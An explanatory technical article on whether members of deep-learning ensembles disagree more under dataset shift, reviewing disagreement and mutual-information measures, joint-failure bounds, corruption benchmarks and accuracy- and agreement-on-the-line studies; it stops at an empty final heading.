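# Whether the members of an AI ensemble disagree more or less when the data shift

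## Ensembles, dataset shift and the ways to measure disagreement

In machine learning, an ensemble is a group of separately trained models that all do the same task. Users combine the members' outputs by averaging or voting, or compare them to find inputs on which the members disagree. The idea is at least two centuries old, and *When are ensembles really effective?* (Theisen, Kim and colleagues, 2023) traces it to Condorcet's jury theorem. The theorem says that if jurors decide independently, and each has the same probability, above one half, of being right, adding jurors makes the majority more likely to be right. This result depends largely on independence, since ten models that make the same mistakes are about as useful as one.

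An ensemble is most useful when the data shift after training, because single models then make more errors, with less warning. Disagreement among the members can grow, hold steady or vanish under such a shift, depending on how the members came to differ, the kind of shift and, to a surprising degree, how one measures disagreement.

### Where the members' differences come from

The most common ensemble of neural networks is the deep ensemble, in which all members have the same architecture and train on the same data. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) describe the method in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*. Each network starts from its own random weights, sees the training examples in its own random order, and learns to output a probability for every class. The ensemble's prediction is the average of those probabilities. On ImageNet, a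 collection of roughly a million photographs in 1,000 classes, the error rate fell from 22.2% for one network to 19.1% for five and 18.7% for ten. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues also tried bagging, an older method that gives each member its own random resample of the data. Bagging made results worse because a resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples. Members of a deep ensemble therefore normally train on all the examples and differ only in their random starting weights and the order in which they see the data.

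That chance comes from the seed, the number that starts a program's random-number generator. The seed fixes the starting weights and the order of the examples. Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, varied the two separately and found that both add to the differences between members, but the starting weights add more.

Members can also differ by design, as in a mixed ensemble, which combines models with different architectures, training objectives or training data. To save computing resources, other methods let the members share most of their weights. BatchEnsemble keeps one set of weights and gives each member only a few small vectors that rescale them. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) compares four such members with a four-member deep ensemble on handwritten digits. The deep ensemble's members gave clearly different predictions, but the BatchEnsemble members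 almost never disagreed, whether the test images were ordinary, shifted or unrelated to the task. The number of members can thus be a poor guide to how many different predictions an ensemble gives.

Language models and many newer image models are trained in two stages, each with its own seed. Pretraining uses a very large, general body of data, and fine-tuning then adapts the model to a narrower task. Because pretraining is by far the more expensive stage, people often build an ensemble by fine-tuning one pretrained model several times with different seeds. All the members then start fine-tuning from the same weights, apart from any newly added output layer. This removes most of what Fort and colleagues found to be the larger source of difference, but it does not by itself determine how much difference remains.

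### Kinds of shift

Dataset shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. Data from the same source as the training set are in-distribution, and data from another source are out-of-distribution. Out-of-distribution data range from slightly blurred photographs to images of things that fit none of the model's classes, and results from one end of this range may not hold at the other.

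Corruption is the easiest kind of dataset shift to produce. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) applied 15 types of corruption to the ImageNet validation images, including noise, motion blur, fog and heavy compression, each at five levels of severity. The correct labels stay the same, so researchers can measure how accuracy and disagreement change as the severity rises. These corruptions represent ordinary image degradation. Damage that an opponent tailors to a particular model is a different and harder problem.

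A re-collected test set introduces a subtler shift. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) repeated the original collection and labelling procedures for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. They tried to reproduce the original distribution but did not quite succeed. Accuracy dropped by 11 to 14 points on the new ImageNet set and by 3 to 15 points on the new CIFAR-10 set. They attributed the drops to slightly harder images.

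The drop was also predictable. On ImageNet, a model's new accuracy was close to 1.11 times its old accuracy, minus 20.2 points, so a model that scored 75% on the old set should score about 63% on the new one. Effective robustness is the accuracy a model achieves above such a prediction, so it excludes good performance on shifted data that comes merely from being accurate in general.

In a new domain, the classes stay the same but the inputs come from a different source. *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2022) uses CINIC-10, for example, which has the same ten classes as CIFAR-10 but with shrunken ImageNet pictures.

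*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) treats inputs from no known class separately from other shifted data. It tests networks trained only on the animals and vehicles of CIFAR-10 on images of house-number digits. *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Xia and Bouganis, 2022) even tests a classifier of everyday objects on frames from colonoscopy videos. Every answer the classifier can give to such inputs is wrong, so all members of an ensemble fail and adding more cannot raise accuracy. The ensemble can only flag these inputs, through low confidence or disagreement among its members.

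### Why members might differ more far from the training data

Researchers usually expect disagreement to grow with distance from the training data. Training pushes every member towards the correct outputs on the same examples, so the members' outputs can differ little near those examples. Further away, the data don't determine what a member should output, and differences due to the members' random seeds should begin to show. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues illustrated this with 20 noisy points along a cubic curve, where combining five networks helped most away from the points. *Perturb and Correct* (Quint, 2026) still relies on this expectation to build an ensemble with little compute. The method makes randomly altered copies of one trained network, then corrects each copy so that they agree on a set of familiar data but can still disagree elsewhere.

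This argument is incomplete because the training data are not the only constraint on a network. Members of a deep ensemble also share an architecture and a training procedure, which may lead them to extrapolate in the same direction. Xia and Bouganis point out that demonstrations of the intuition tend to use toy problems with very few input dimensions, where the members' curves almost have to spread apart. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), a study of networks that stand in for engineering simulations, treats this as something to check case by case, because an ensemble whose members have converged on highly correlated solutions shows little uncertainty even where their common prediction is wrong. In the extreme case, called diversity collapse, members give nearly identical predictions exactly where they should disagree because they are wrong or lack data.

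### Measuring difference on one input

The simplest measure is the disagreement rate, the share of inputs on which two members give different answers. Agreement is one minus the disagreement rate. For larger ensembles, one averages the rate over all pairs of members. An operator can compute it on live data because it doesn't require correct labels, but it discards everything except each member's top answer.

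Diversity, in the sense of how far the members' probabilities differ, keeps that information. One version is variance. For each class, take the variance of the members' probabilities, then add up over the classes. Another is mutual information, which rests on entropy, a measure of how spread out a probability distribution is. For $M$ members with predicted distributions $p_1, \dots, p_M$ and average $\bar p$,

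$$\text{mutual information} = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m), \qquad H(p) = -\sum_c p(c)\ln p(c).$$

The first term is the total uncertainty of the ensemble and the second is the average member uncertainty. Mutual information is what remains of the total after subtracting how unsure the members are individually. (Abe and colleagues call the same quantity Jensen–Shannon divergence.)

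If one member of a two-member, two-class ensemble outputs (0.9, 0.1) and the other outputs (0.1, 0.9), the average is (0.5, 0.5), which has an entropy of 0.69 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). Each member's own entropy is 0.33, so the mutual information is about 0.37. If both members instead output (0.5, 0.5), the average and its entropy are the same, but each member's entropy is also 0.69, so the mutual information is zero. The averaged prediction alone can't distinguish the first case, in which two confident members contradict each other, from the second, in which both are uncertain.

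The ensemble's uncertainty splits the same way when variance measures disagreement. Abe and colleagues measure uncertainty as one minus the sum of the squared probabilities, and show that the ensemble's uncertainty equals the variance between its members' predictions plus the members' average uncertainty. For the two confident members that gives 0.50 = 0.32 + 0.18, and for the undecided pair 0.50 = 0 + 0.50.

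In both splits, total uncertainty has a ceiling, 0.69 nats for two classes, so the more uncertain the members' individual predictions are, the lower the maximum possible diversity. Xia and Bouganis note that high diversity requires members to disagree confidently. If a shift makes every member's predictions uncertain, mutual information may stay low for that reason alone.

The measures can also contradict one another. Members at (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6) give different answers but have a mutual information of only 0.02 nats, whereas members at (0.9, 0.1) and (0.55, 0.45) give the same answer and have a mutual information of 0.08 nats. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, review the criticism that mutual information understates real differences between members whose predictions are spread out. They also warn against reading too much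 into the usual names for the two parts, "epistemic" uncertainty (from lack of knowledge) for mutual information and "aleatoric" uncertainty (from noise in the data) for average member uncertainty. The split is a modelling convention, and the same variability can count as either kind depending on the model.

### Measuring how often members fail together

None of these measures involves the correct answer. For backup, what counts is the joint failure rate, the share of inputs on which two or more members are wrong together. Disagreement and joint failure are connected by simple counting. Suppose two members each err at rate $e$. Let $q$ be the share of inputs on which both are wrong and $s$ the share on which exactly one is. Adding the two members' errors counts each joint failure twice and each single failure once, so $2e = 2q + s$, or

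$$q = e - \frac{s}{2}.$$

Kim (2026), in *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, uses this identity, with $e$ as the mean error rate when the two members' rates differ. Whenever exactly one member is right, their answers must differ, so $s$ cannot exceed the disagreement rate $d$. Hence

$$q \ge e - \frac{d}{2}.$$

With only two possible answers, the bound is exact. With more, both members can be wrong in different ways, and the true joint failure rate exceeds the bound by half the share of inputs on which that happens. Because this lower bound requires only a disagreement rate and an error rate, it can be calculated even when a study doesn't report joint failures. If the error rate rises by ten percentage points, disagreement must rise by twenty to offset this and keep the bound unchanged.

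Some joint failures would occur by coincidence. Two independent members would fail together on $e^2$ of inputs, and error correlation describes how far the real figure exceeds that. The standard version is the correlation coefficient between the two members' errors, which is zero for independent errors and one for identical errors. For equal error rates it is

$$\rho = \frac{q - e^2}{e(1-e)}.$$

*Diversity of Ensembles for Data Stream Classification* (2019) describes how Leo Breiman, who devised random forests, used the average correlation between pairs of members to bound a forest's error. A cruder measure is the ratio $q/e^2$, the rate at which two members fail together divided by the rate expected if they failed independently.

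An invented example shows how one of these numbers can rise while another falls. Two ensemble members choose between two answers, first on in-distribution data and then on shifted data.

| | In distribution | After the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Each member wrong | 5% | 40% |
| Both wrong | 1.7% | 28.25% |
| Exactly one wrong (disagreement rate) | 6.6% | 23.5% |
| Error correlation | 0.305 | 0.51 |
| Joint failures relative to independence | 6.8 times | 1.8 times |
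| Share of one member's errors that the other also makes | 34% | 71% |
| Disagreement divided by error | 1.32 | 0.59 |

When the data shift, the members' errors become more correlated, and the members fail together on more than a quarter of all inputs. Yet disagreement more than triples, and joint failures fall from 6.8 to 1.8 times the rate expected if the members failed independently.

The ratio is misleading here because its maximum falls as the error rate rises. The rate of joint failures cannot exceed $e$, so the ratio cannot exceed $1/e$, which is 20 when members err on 5% of inputs and only 2.5 when they err on 40%. The correlation coefficient corrects for this by dividing the ratio's excess over one by the largest excess possible. It is about 0.31 (5.8/19) before the shift and about 0.51 (0.77/1.5) after it.

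After the shift, agreement from the second member gives almost no reassurance that an answer is right, even though the two members disagree more often than before. Before the shift, an answer on which both members agree is wrong 1.8% of the time, compared with 5% for one member alone. After the shift, the figures are 37% and 40%.

Models with similar data and training tend to share their mistakes. *Wrong Together* (2026) tests AI models that simulate human users and attributes 58% of the variance in their errors to a component common to all the simulators. An error they all make does not show up as disagreement, however many simulators are compared.

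### Three questions about disagreement

"Do members disagree more when the data shift?" can mean at least three things, and an experiment that answers one of them may be little help in answering the others.

*Does disagreement rise at all?* This takes only the raw disagreement rate or diversity on both kinds of data. A rise is weak evidence of anything, because less accurate members have more room to differ. Fort and colleagues worked out the rate for members whose predictions are unrelated except through the correct answer. With $C$ classes and equal error rates it is

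$$2e(1-e) + e^2\,\frac{C-2}{C-1}.$$

With ten classes, two ensemble members that err independently, with errors spread evenly over the wrong classes, disagree on about 10% of inputs when each errs on 5% and about 62% when each errs on 40%. Some researchers therefore divide disagreement by the error rate before comparing models. Kim also found that, among 30 large language models on unshifted benchmarks, several standard diversity measures largely reflected the members' accuracy.

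Shifted inputs tend to make individual members less sure, and unsure members easily give different answers. To test whether disagreement rises beyond what this uncertainty explains, Abe and colleagues compare familiar and shifted inputs at the same level of average member uncertainty. If the intuition about unconstrained members is right, the shifted inputs should still show more diversity. If they do not, disagreement adds little warning beyond that uncertainty, and an operator might get much the same signal from one model's confidence with much less computation.

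Whether disagreement rises as fast as error matters most to anyone counting on a second model to catch the first one's mistakes. Theisen and colleagues define the disagreement-error ratio as the average disagreement rate divided by the average error rate. They prove that, if the ensemble satisfies a mild condition that rules out pathological cases, the fraction of the average error that a majority vote removes is at most this ratio. With two classes, that fraction is also at least the ratio minus one.

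For a large ensemble whose pairs of members behave like the invented pair, the theorem guarantees that voting removes at least 32% of the average error before the shift. After the shift, it guarantees only that the reduction is between 0% and 59%. Voting may also fail to benefit from disagreement, even when there is plenty of it. In all 31,900 small groups of language models that Kim examined, some member correctly answered questions that the group's best member got wrong, yet among groups of three the majority vote beat the best member only about 10% of the time.

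## Deep ensembles on corrupted images: the early case for growing disagreement

The belief that ensemble members disagree more on unfamiliar data owes much to three papers from between 2016 and 2019. Researchers at Google and DeepMind wrote all three, and Balaji Lakshminarayanan co-authored each. The papers made a strong case that deep ensembles handle dataset shift better than most alternatives of the time. But only Fort and colleagues measured how much the members' predictions diverge as images degrade. The other two papers relied almost entirely on the averaged prediction.

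### The recipe and its first tests

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues recommend five networks by default. Each trains with a proper scoring rule, a loss whose expected value is lowest when the network outputs the true probabilities. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, is one. An optional step, adversarial training, adds copies of the training images with small changes chosen to increase the network's loss, which smooths its predictions around each example. This helped on handwritten digits, but on photographs of house numbers the benefit shrank as the ensemble grew. The networks train independently, and nothing in the method is designed to make them differ.

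To test the method on unfamiliar inputs, they trained networks on handwritten digits, showed them images of letters and measured the entropy of the averaged prediction. Entropy on the letters rose as they added members, and much faster than with Monte Carlo dropout, a method that needs less computation because it randomly switches off parts of one trained network and averages several passes. Results were similar when networks trained on house numbers were shown pictures of objects, and when networks trained only on ImageNet's dogs were shown images from its other categories.

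This entropy includes the members' individual uncertainty, so a high value alone doesn't show that they disagree. Its rise with ensemble size is better evidence. Adding networks trained in the same way doesn't change how unsure the members are on average, so apart from chance, the rise must come from differences between them. On ordinary digits entropy stayed low, so mutual information, which can't exceed it, was low too. The members therefore differed more on letters than on digits, although the paper doesn't report by how much.

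Lakshminarayanan and colleagues also defined disagreement directly, as mutual information times the number of members, but used it only to choose example images. The members agreed most on the letter I and some forms of J, which look like a handwritten 1. An operator who took agreement as a sign of safety would have accepted those images.

### A benchmark of averaged predictions

Ovadia and colleagues tested the idea on a much larger scale. They trained ten-member ensembles of ResNets, a standard family of image networks, with 20 layers for CIFAR-10 and 50 for ImageNet. They then applied 16 types of corruption at five intensities, producing 80 damaged versions of each test set. They also ran the house-number test on the CIFAR-10 networks. They compared the ensembles with other methods, including a single network, Monte Carlo dropout and temperature scaling, which adjusts one network's confidence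 by a constant fitted on ordinary held-out data.

Besides accuracy, they measured calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. To compute the expected calibration error, one sorts predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\bigr|,$$

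where $n_b$ of the $N$ predictions fall in bin $b$. A model that is 90% confident on average but right only 70% of the time has a calibration error of at least 20 percentage points.

Accuracy and calibration got worse for every method as the corruption intensified. Ensembles had the highest accuracy under shift on both image sets. On calibration, the methods were close at low intensity and ensembles pulled ahead at higher ones. Ovadia and colleagues plotted these results by intensity, and tabulated only the quartiles of calibration error over all the corrupted test sets. In percentage points, these were:

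| | Single network | Temperature scaling | Ten-member ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, lower quartile | 5.7 | 2.2 | 3.1 |
| CIFAR-10, median | 12.7 | 4.9 | 3.7 |
| CIFAR-10, upper quartile | 28.8 | 18.0 | 11.0 |
| ImageNet, lower quartile | 5.7 | 3.1 | 2.2 |
| ImageNet, median | 10.2 | 7.2 | 3.2 |
| ImageNet, upper quartile | 16.4 | 12.9 | 5.3 |

The ensemble's advantage is large, but on a quarter of the corrupted CIFAR-10 sets its calibration error was still about 11 points or more. Larger ensembles would probably not have fixed this, since most of the gain came from the first five members, though performance kept improving up to 50.

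An ensemble also has more weights in total than a single network, which might explain its advantage. To test this, Ovadia and colleagues doubled the number of filters, the pattern detectors in each layer, in the single CIFAR-10 network and in the dropout network. At medium to high shift, the wider networks were no more accurate and no better calibrated than the originals, so the extra size alone did not reproduce the ensemble's advantage. The control is useful but limited, because doubling the filters roughly quadruples the weights, while a ten-member ensemble has ten times as many as a single network. Abe and colleagues later used larger single models to challenge the case for ensembles.

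The ensemble also didn't do best on every dataset. A variational method, which learns a probability distribution over one network's weights, did better than the ensemble on rotated and shifted handwritten digits. On advertising data, dropout gave better probabilities than the ensemble once the researchers had randomly scrambled more than 60% of the categorical values.

None of these experiments compared members with one another, but the calibration results give some indirect information about disagreement. An ensemble's confidence is the average probability that its members give to the ensemble's top class. This equals the members' average confidence if they all favour that class, and is lower if any member favours another. Likewise, the ensemble's accuracy can differ from the members' average only where their answers differ. So an ensemble can be much less overconfident overall than its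 members only if they often give different answers.

On CIFAR-10, the gap in calibration error between the single network and the ensemble is 2.6 points at the lower quartile and 17.8 at the upper quartile. This suggests that the ensemble's members disagree more as the images become more corrupted. The inference is rough, because the quartiles for the two methods may fall on different corruptions and the measure treats overconfidence and underconfidence alike.

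The results on house numbers are weaker evidence. The ensemble's averaged prediction had high entropy on these images, but temperature scaling had the highest entropy of all the methods. Temperature scaling uses a single network, so none of its entropy can come from disagreement.

### Why separate starting points matter

Fort and colleagues asked why random starting weights should be enough to make an ensemble work. They explain this with a loss landscape, in which every possible setting of a network's weights has a height equal to its loss and training moves downhill. Two networks with different starting weights can settle in different low regions and compute different functions. Most methods that need less compute train once and then sample variations around the solution they find, and these variations may all make nearly the same predictions.

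"Deep Ensembles: A Loss Landscape Perspective" compared separately trained networks with networks sampled in four ways around a single trained one. One method moved the trained network's weights in random directions, and another switched off random units. The other two drew new weights from normal distributions fitted to the weights from the last steps of training. The sampled networks could have weights quite far from the original's and still give similar answers, whereas separately trained networks had almost unrelated weights and gave clearly different answers.

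To allow for differences in accuracy, Fort and colleagues divided the disagreement rate by the error rate and plotted the result against accuracy. Separately trained networks had the best combination of accuracy and disagreement on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a similar collection with 100 classes) and ImageNet. Their advantage was larger on harder tasks and with stronger networks. Even so, training from different seeds did not make their errors independent, since they disagreed less than networks with unrelated errors would.

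Another experiment tested networks that share a starting point. It used a cyclic training method, which repeatedly raises the learning rate (the size of each training step) so that one run can leave its current solution and find others. On both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the networks collected this way were less diverse than networks trained from separate starts. The authors suspect that the shared initialization reduced their diversity.

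The dataset-shift experiment measured how much the predictions of five networks from each method diverged at each corruption intensity. Separately trained networks diverged most, and the gap between them and the sampled networks was larger on corrupted images. This is the direct evidence for the early belief that disagreement grows under shift, but the results appear in a plot without printed values, and the experiment used a small network with only 71% accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images.

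For the house-number images, the paper reports disagreement values of 0.384 for separate runs, 0.153 for snapshots from one run, and between 0.034 and 0.155 for the sampling methods tested. These values are best compared only with one another, because its formula adds up the members' divergences without dividing by the number of members.

### Newer measurements

Many researchers now assume that ensemble members disagree more when the data shift. Şuteu and Şerban (2026) adopt this as an empirical premise in *Controllable Diversity in Normalization-Based Implicit Ensembles via Softmax-Temperature Modulation*. They cite Ovadia and colleagues as well as Fort and colleagues, but only the latter compared ensemble members with each other.

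Gillis and Trappenberg still call deep ensembles the "de facto gold standard" for estimating uncertainty, but they base their top rating on benchmarks from 2019 and 2020. They caution that the ensembles' advantage narrows once the individual members are well calibrated, and they list diversity under shift as an open research direction.

*Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* reports the numbers missing from the early papers. Its deep ensemble is four 18-layer ResNets trained on CIFAR-10. The last row is total uncertainty minus mutual information.

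| | Ordinary test images | Corrupted, severity 5 | House numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble accuracy | 95.2% | 57.5% | no correct answer |
| Calibration error (points) | 0.7 | 20.6 | no correct answer |
| Total uncertainty | 0.136 | 0.593 | 0.829 |
| Mutual information | 0.037 | 0.176 | 0.277 |
| Average member uncertainty | 0.099 | 0.417 | 0.552 |

Diversity is almost five times as high on the corrupted images as on ordinary ones, and more than seven times as high on house numbers. But the members' individual uncertainty also rises, by factors of about four and six, so mutual information increases only from 27% of total uncertainty to 30% on the corrupted images and 33% on house numbers.

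The ensemble's errors grow faster than its diversity. Its error rate rises almost ninefold, from 4.8% on ordinary images to 42.5% on images corrupted at severity 5. Averaging the members' predictions also removes a much smaller share of the mistakes on corrupted images. The ensemble makes 19% fewer errors than a single network on ordinary images (4.8% against 5.9%), but only 4% fewer at severity 5 (42.5% against 44.2%). Monte Carlo dropout was about as accurate as the ensemble on the corrupted images (57.8% against 57.5%), with half the ensemble's mutual information.

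The growth factor can mislead on its own. BatchEnsemble's mutual information also rose fourfold under corruption, but only from 0.002 to 0.008, so its members' predictions remained almost identical.

Şuteu and Şerban report accuracy and calibration at each severity, averaged over 15 corruption types. One of their four-member ensembles consists of Wide ResNets, a wider version of the ResNet, trained from scratch on CIFAR-100. The other consists of vision transformers, a newer type of image network, all fine-tuned for ImageNet from the same pretrained weights.

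| Corruption severity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet ensemble, accuracy (%) | 75.8 | 71.5 | 66.9 | 60.5 | 49.0 |
| Wide ResNet ensemble, calibration error (points) | 5.6 | 6.8 | 8.1 | 10.7 | 16.7 |
| Single transformer, accuracy (%) | 73.8 | 68.0 | 62.7 | 53.0 | 39.9 |
| Transformer ensemble, accuracy (%) | 76.1 | 70.9 | 66.0 | 57.0 | 43.9 |
| Transformer ensemble, calibration error (points) | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 0.9 |

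The transformer ensemble stayed well calibrated throughout, while a single transformer's calibration error rose from 4.2 to 9.6 points. But when Şuteu and Şerban fine-tuned transformers for CIFAR-100 instead, the ensemble's calibration error rose from 5.4 to 17.1 points.

On ImageNet, the ensemble's accuracy gain over a single model grows with the severity of the corruption, from 2.3 to 4.0 percentage points. But single models make many more errors on badly corrupted images, so the share of errors that the ensemble removes falls slightly, from 8.7% to 6.7%.

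Deep ensembles are also no longer the best method in every such comparison. At severity 5 on CIFAR-100, Şuteu and Şerban's method was 3.6 points more accurate than the Wide ResNet ensemble and had a calibration error of only 6.5 points. The method's four members share all their weights except those in the output layers and the layers that rescale the network's internal signals. Good calibration on corrupted images is therefore poor evidence that one method's members differ more than another's.

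## Hundreds of image classifiers: agreement falls in step with accuracy

The experiments on corrupted images compared a few ensemble members at a time. Two larger studies, from 2021 and 2022, compared hundreds of image classifiers. They found that on many kinds of shift, accuracy on the shifted data has a nearly linear relationship to accuracy on the original data, and the same is true of agreement between classifiers. Where both relationships hold, disagreement grows about as fast as error.

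### Accuracy on a line

The near-linear relationship that Recht and colleagues found between accuracy on the old and new ImageNet test sets is common. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to vision transformers, and plotted each one's accuracy on shifted data against its accuracy in distribution.

Before fitting a line, they applied the probit transform to both accuracies. The transform, written $\Phi^{-1}$, is the inverse of the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. It turns 50% into 0, 84% into about 1 and 95% into about 1.64. Raw accuracies can't exceed 100%, so a straight line through them has to fail somewhere, and the transform removes that ceiling. The fitted line is

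$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{shifted accuracy}) = m\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{in-distribution accuracy}) + b,$$

with slope $m$ and bias $b$. The quality of the fit is $R^2$, the share of the variation in shifted accuracy that the line accounts for.

| Training data | Shifted test data | Models | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Re-collected test set (CIFAR-10.2) | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10 | 949 | 0.991 |
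| CIFAR-10 | Fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| CIFAR-10 | Changed brightness | 519 | 0.940 |
| ImageNet | Re-collected test set | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images (FMoW) | Later years, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photographs (iWildCam), pretrained models | New camera locations | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife photographs, models trained from scratch | New camera locations | 63 | 0.536 |

Changing a model's size, training time or number of training examples almost always moved it along the line relating ordinary accuracy to accuracy on CIFAR-10.2's shifted images. A classifier's ordinary accuracy was therefore nearly enough to predict its accuracy on the shifted images.

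The worst exception was Camelyon17, a set of tissue slides used to test tumour detection. The shifted slides come from a hospital absent from the training data. Models with 95% accuracy in distribution scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% at the new hospital. The spread remained after each model's results were averaged over ten training runs, so it isn't due only to random seeds. Two models at opposite ends of that range must disagree on at least 45% of the new slides, although both had 95% accuracy in distribution.

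### Agreement on the same line

In *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022), Christina Baek, Yiding Jiang, Aditi Raghunathan and Zico Kolter then made the same kind of plot for pairs of networks. Each point is a pair, and the axes show how often its two members agree on ordinary and on shifted data, again after the probit transform. The networks had many architectures, and the shifts included re-collected test sets, corruptions such as fog and snow, satellite images, wildlife photographs and the Camelyon17 slides.

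They reported that when the networks' accuracies lie close to a line, the agreements between pairs of networks also lie close to a line, with nearly the same slope and intercept. They also reported that the agreements scatter when the accuracies do.

Neither line held on Camelyon17 or iWildCam. Miller and colleagues had counted iWildCam among their linear trends, but the fit for models trained from scratch was poor, and pretrained models followed a different line. The match between the two lines also seemed to be specific to neural networks. Older kinds of classifier followed the accuracy line, but their agreement had a different slope. (Later work found the same pair of lines in some ensembles of fine-tuned foundation models.)

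The match is useful because measuring agreement requires no labels. An operator with several networks can compute how often each pair agrees on ordinary data and on unlabelled new data, and fit a line to the results. If the points lie close to the line, the operator can estimate a network's accuracy on the new data by applying the line's slope and bias to the network's known accuracy on ordinary data.

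### How many mistakes two networks still share

For CIFAR-10 images with artificial snow, the agreement line has a slope of 0.766 and a bias of −0.266. The accuracy line has a slope of 0.762 and a bias of −0.289. Since $\Phi^{-1}(0.95) = 1.645$, a pair that agrees on 95% of ordinary images, and a network that is right on 95% of them, should move to

$$\text{agreement: } \Phi(0.766 \times 1.645 - 0.266) = \Phi(0.994) \approx 84.0\%,$$

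$$\text{accuracy: } \Phi(0.762 \times 1.645 - 0.289) = \Phi(0.964) \approx 83.3\%.$$

An operator without labels who used the agreement line would overestimate the network's accuracy by less than one point.

Disagreement has more than tripled, from 5% to 16.0%, but error has risen slightly more, from 5% to 16.7%. The joint failure rate is at least the error rate minus half the disagreement rate. So if both networks in the pair are 95% accurate on ordinary images, they are wrong together on at least 2.5% of those images and at least 8.7% of the snowy ones. Both minimums are about half of each network's errors. If their errors were independent, they would be wrong together on 0.25% of ordinary images and 2.8% of snowy ones.

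An answer is still more likely to be right when these two networks agree on it. On ordinary images, at most 2.6% of the answers they agree on are wrong, compared with 5% of the answers from one network alone. On snowy images, at most 10.4% are wrong, compared with 16.7% for one network. But an operator who accepts every agreed answer could let through several times as many errors on snowy images as on ordinary ones.

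The lines describe only how agreement changes, so the result also depends on how often the networks agreed to begin with. The next table applies the same two lines to other pairs of networks that are 95% accurate on ordinary images.

| Agreement on ordinary images | Agreement on snowy images | Minimum share of errors in common, ordinary | Minimum share of errors in common, snowy |
|---|---|---|---|
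| 91% | 77.7% | 10% | 33% |
| 95% | 84.0% | 50% | 52% |
| 97% | 88.0% | 70% | 64% |

Two classifiers that agree on 91% of ordinary images could be making their errors on almost entirely different images, but under snow they must share at least a third of their errors. So if a pair like this follows the agreement line, its errors may be less independent after the shift than they seemed before it.

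### Disagreement as an estimate of error

Networks that differ only in their seeds are usually close to the middle row of that table. Disagreement between two networks with the same error rate can range from zero, if their errors coincide, to twice the error rate, if their errors never overlap. In *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) found that it is typically close to the error rate itself. Preetum Nakkiran and Yamini Bansal had reported this in 2020 for networks trained on separate datasets. The 2021 paper showed that, surprisingly, it nearly held for networks trained on the same data.

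Jiang and colleagues averaged the following rates over 100 ResNets, each trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. The last column shows the joint-failure bound applied to their figures.

| What differs between the two networks | Test error | Disagreement | Minimum share of errors in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | 33.7% | 30.7% | 54% |
| Order of the examples | 33.5% | 30.2% | 55% |
| Training data | 34.1% | 35.4% | 48% |
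| Training data and starting weights | 33.6% | 34.8% | 48% |

Even networks that had no training example in common shared at least 48% of their errors. The order of the examples mattered about as much as the starting weights, whereas Fort and colleagues had found that the weights mattered more.

Jiang and colleagues explain the near-equality by calibration. They imagine a very large ensemble in which each network votes for one class, and treat the share of votes for a class as the ensemble's confidence in it. The ensemble is calibrated if, when a class gets a share $q$ of the votes, it is the correct class for a share $q$ of those inputs.

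For two classes, take the inputs on which a share $q$ of the networks vote for class A. Two networks picked at random disagree on these inputs with probability $2q(1-q)$. If the ensemble is calibrated, A is correct on a share $q$ of them, where a random network is wrong with probability $1-q$. B is correct on the rest, where a random network is wrong with probability $q$. The expected error is therefore $q(1-q) + (1-q)q = 2q(1-q)$, which equals the disagreement. Calibration means that the true labels are distributed like the votes of one more network, so on average a network disagrees with another member as often as it is wrong.

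The equality fails if the votes are overconfident. Suppose 90% of the networks vote for A on some group of inputs. Two random networks disagree on 18% of them, and if A is correct 90% of the time, the expected error is also 18%. If the data shift so that A is correct only 60% of the time but the votes stay the same, the error rises to 42% while disagreement remains at 18%.

Jiang and colleagues also tested the equality under shift on PACS, a collection of photographs, art, cartoons and sketches of the same seven classes. The equality nearly held for networks pretrained on ImageNet in most combinations of training and test style. The exceptions were training on photographs and testing on cartoons or sketches, and training on sketches and testing on photographs.

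The main objection is that the explanation is circular. Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, point out that checking calibration on new data requires labels, and anyone who has labels can measure the error directly. The alternative is to assume that calibration carries over from familiar data. They tested that assumption with 25 Wide ResNets trained on CIFAR-10. Calibration, which the guarantee depends on, got worse as they included inputs with more disagreement, both on CIFAR-10 and on the shifted CINIC-10 images, and it was markedly worse on CINIC-10 overall.

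Kirsch and Gal also showed that the argument doesn't need an ensemble. If two answers are drawn at random from one calibrated network's probabilities, their expected disagreement equals the expected error of such answers. This kind of disagreement measures total uncertainty, so the fact that it can predict error doesn't show that the prediction depends on differences between members.

The empirical pattern held up better than the explanation for it. In the same experiment, test error rose almost linearly with disagreement and the gap between them levelled off, even as calibration deteriorated. Disagreement can therefore estimate error well under some shifts, but an operator can't identify those shifts from calibration measured on old data.

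### Why the lines might appear

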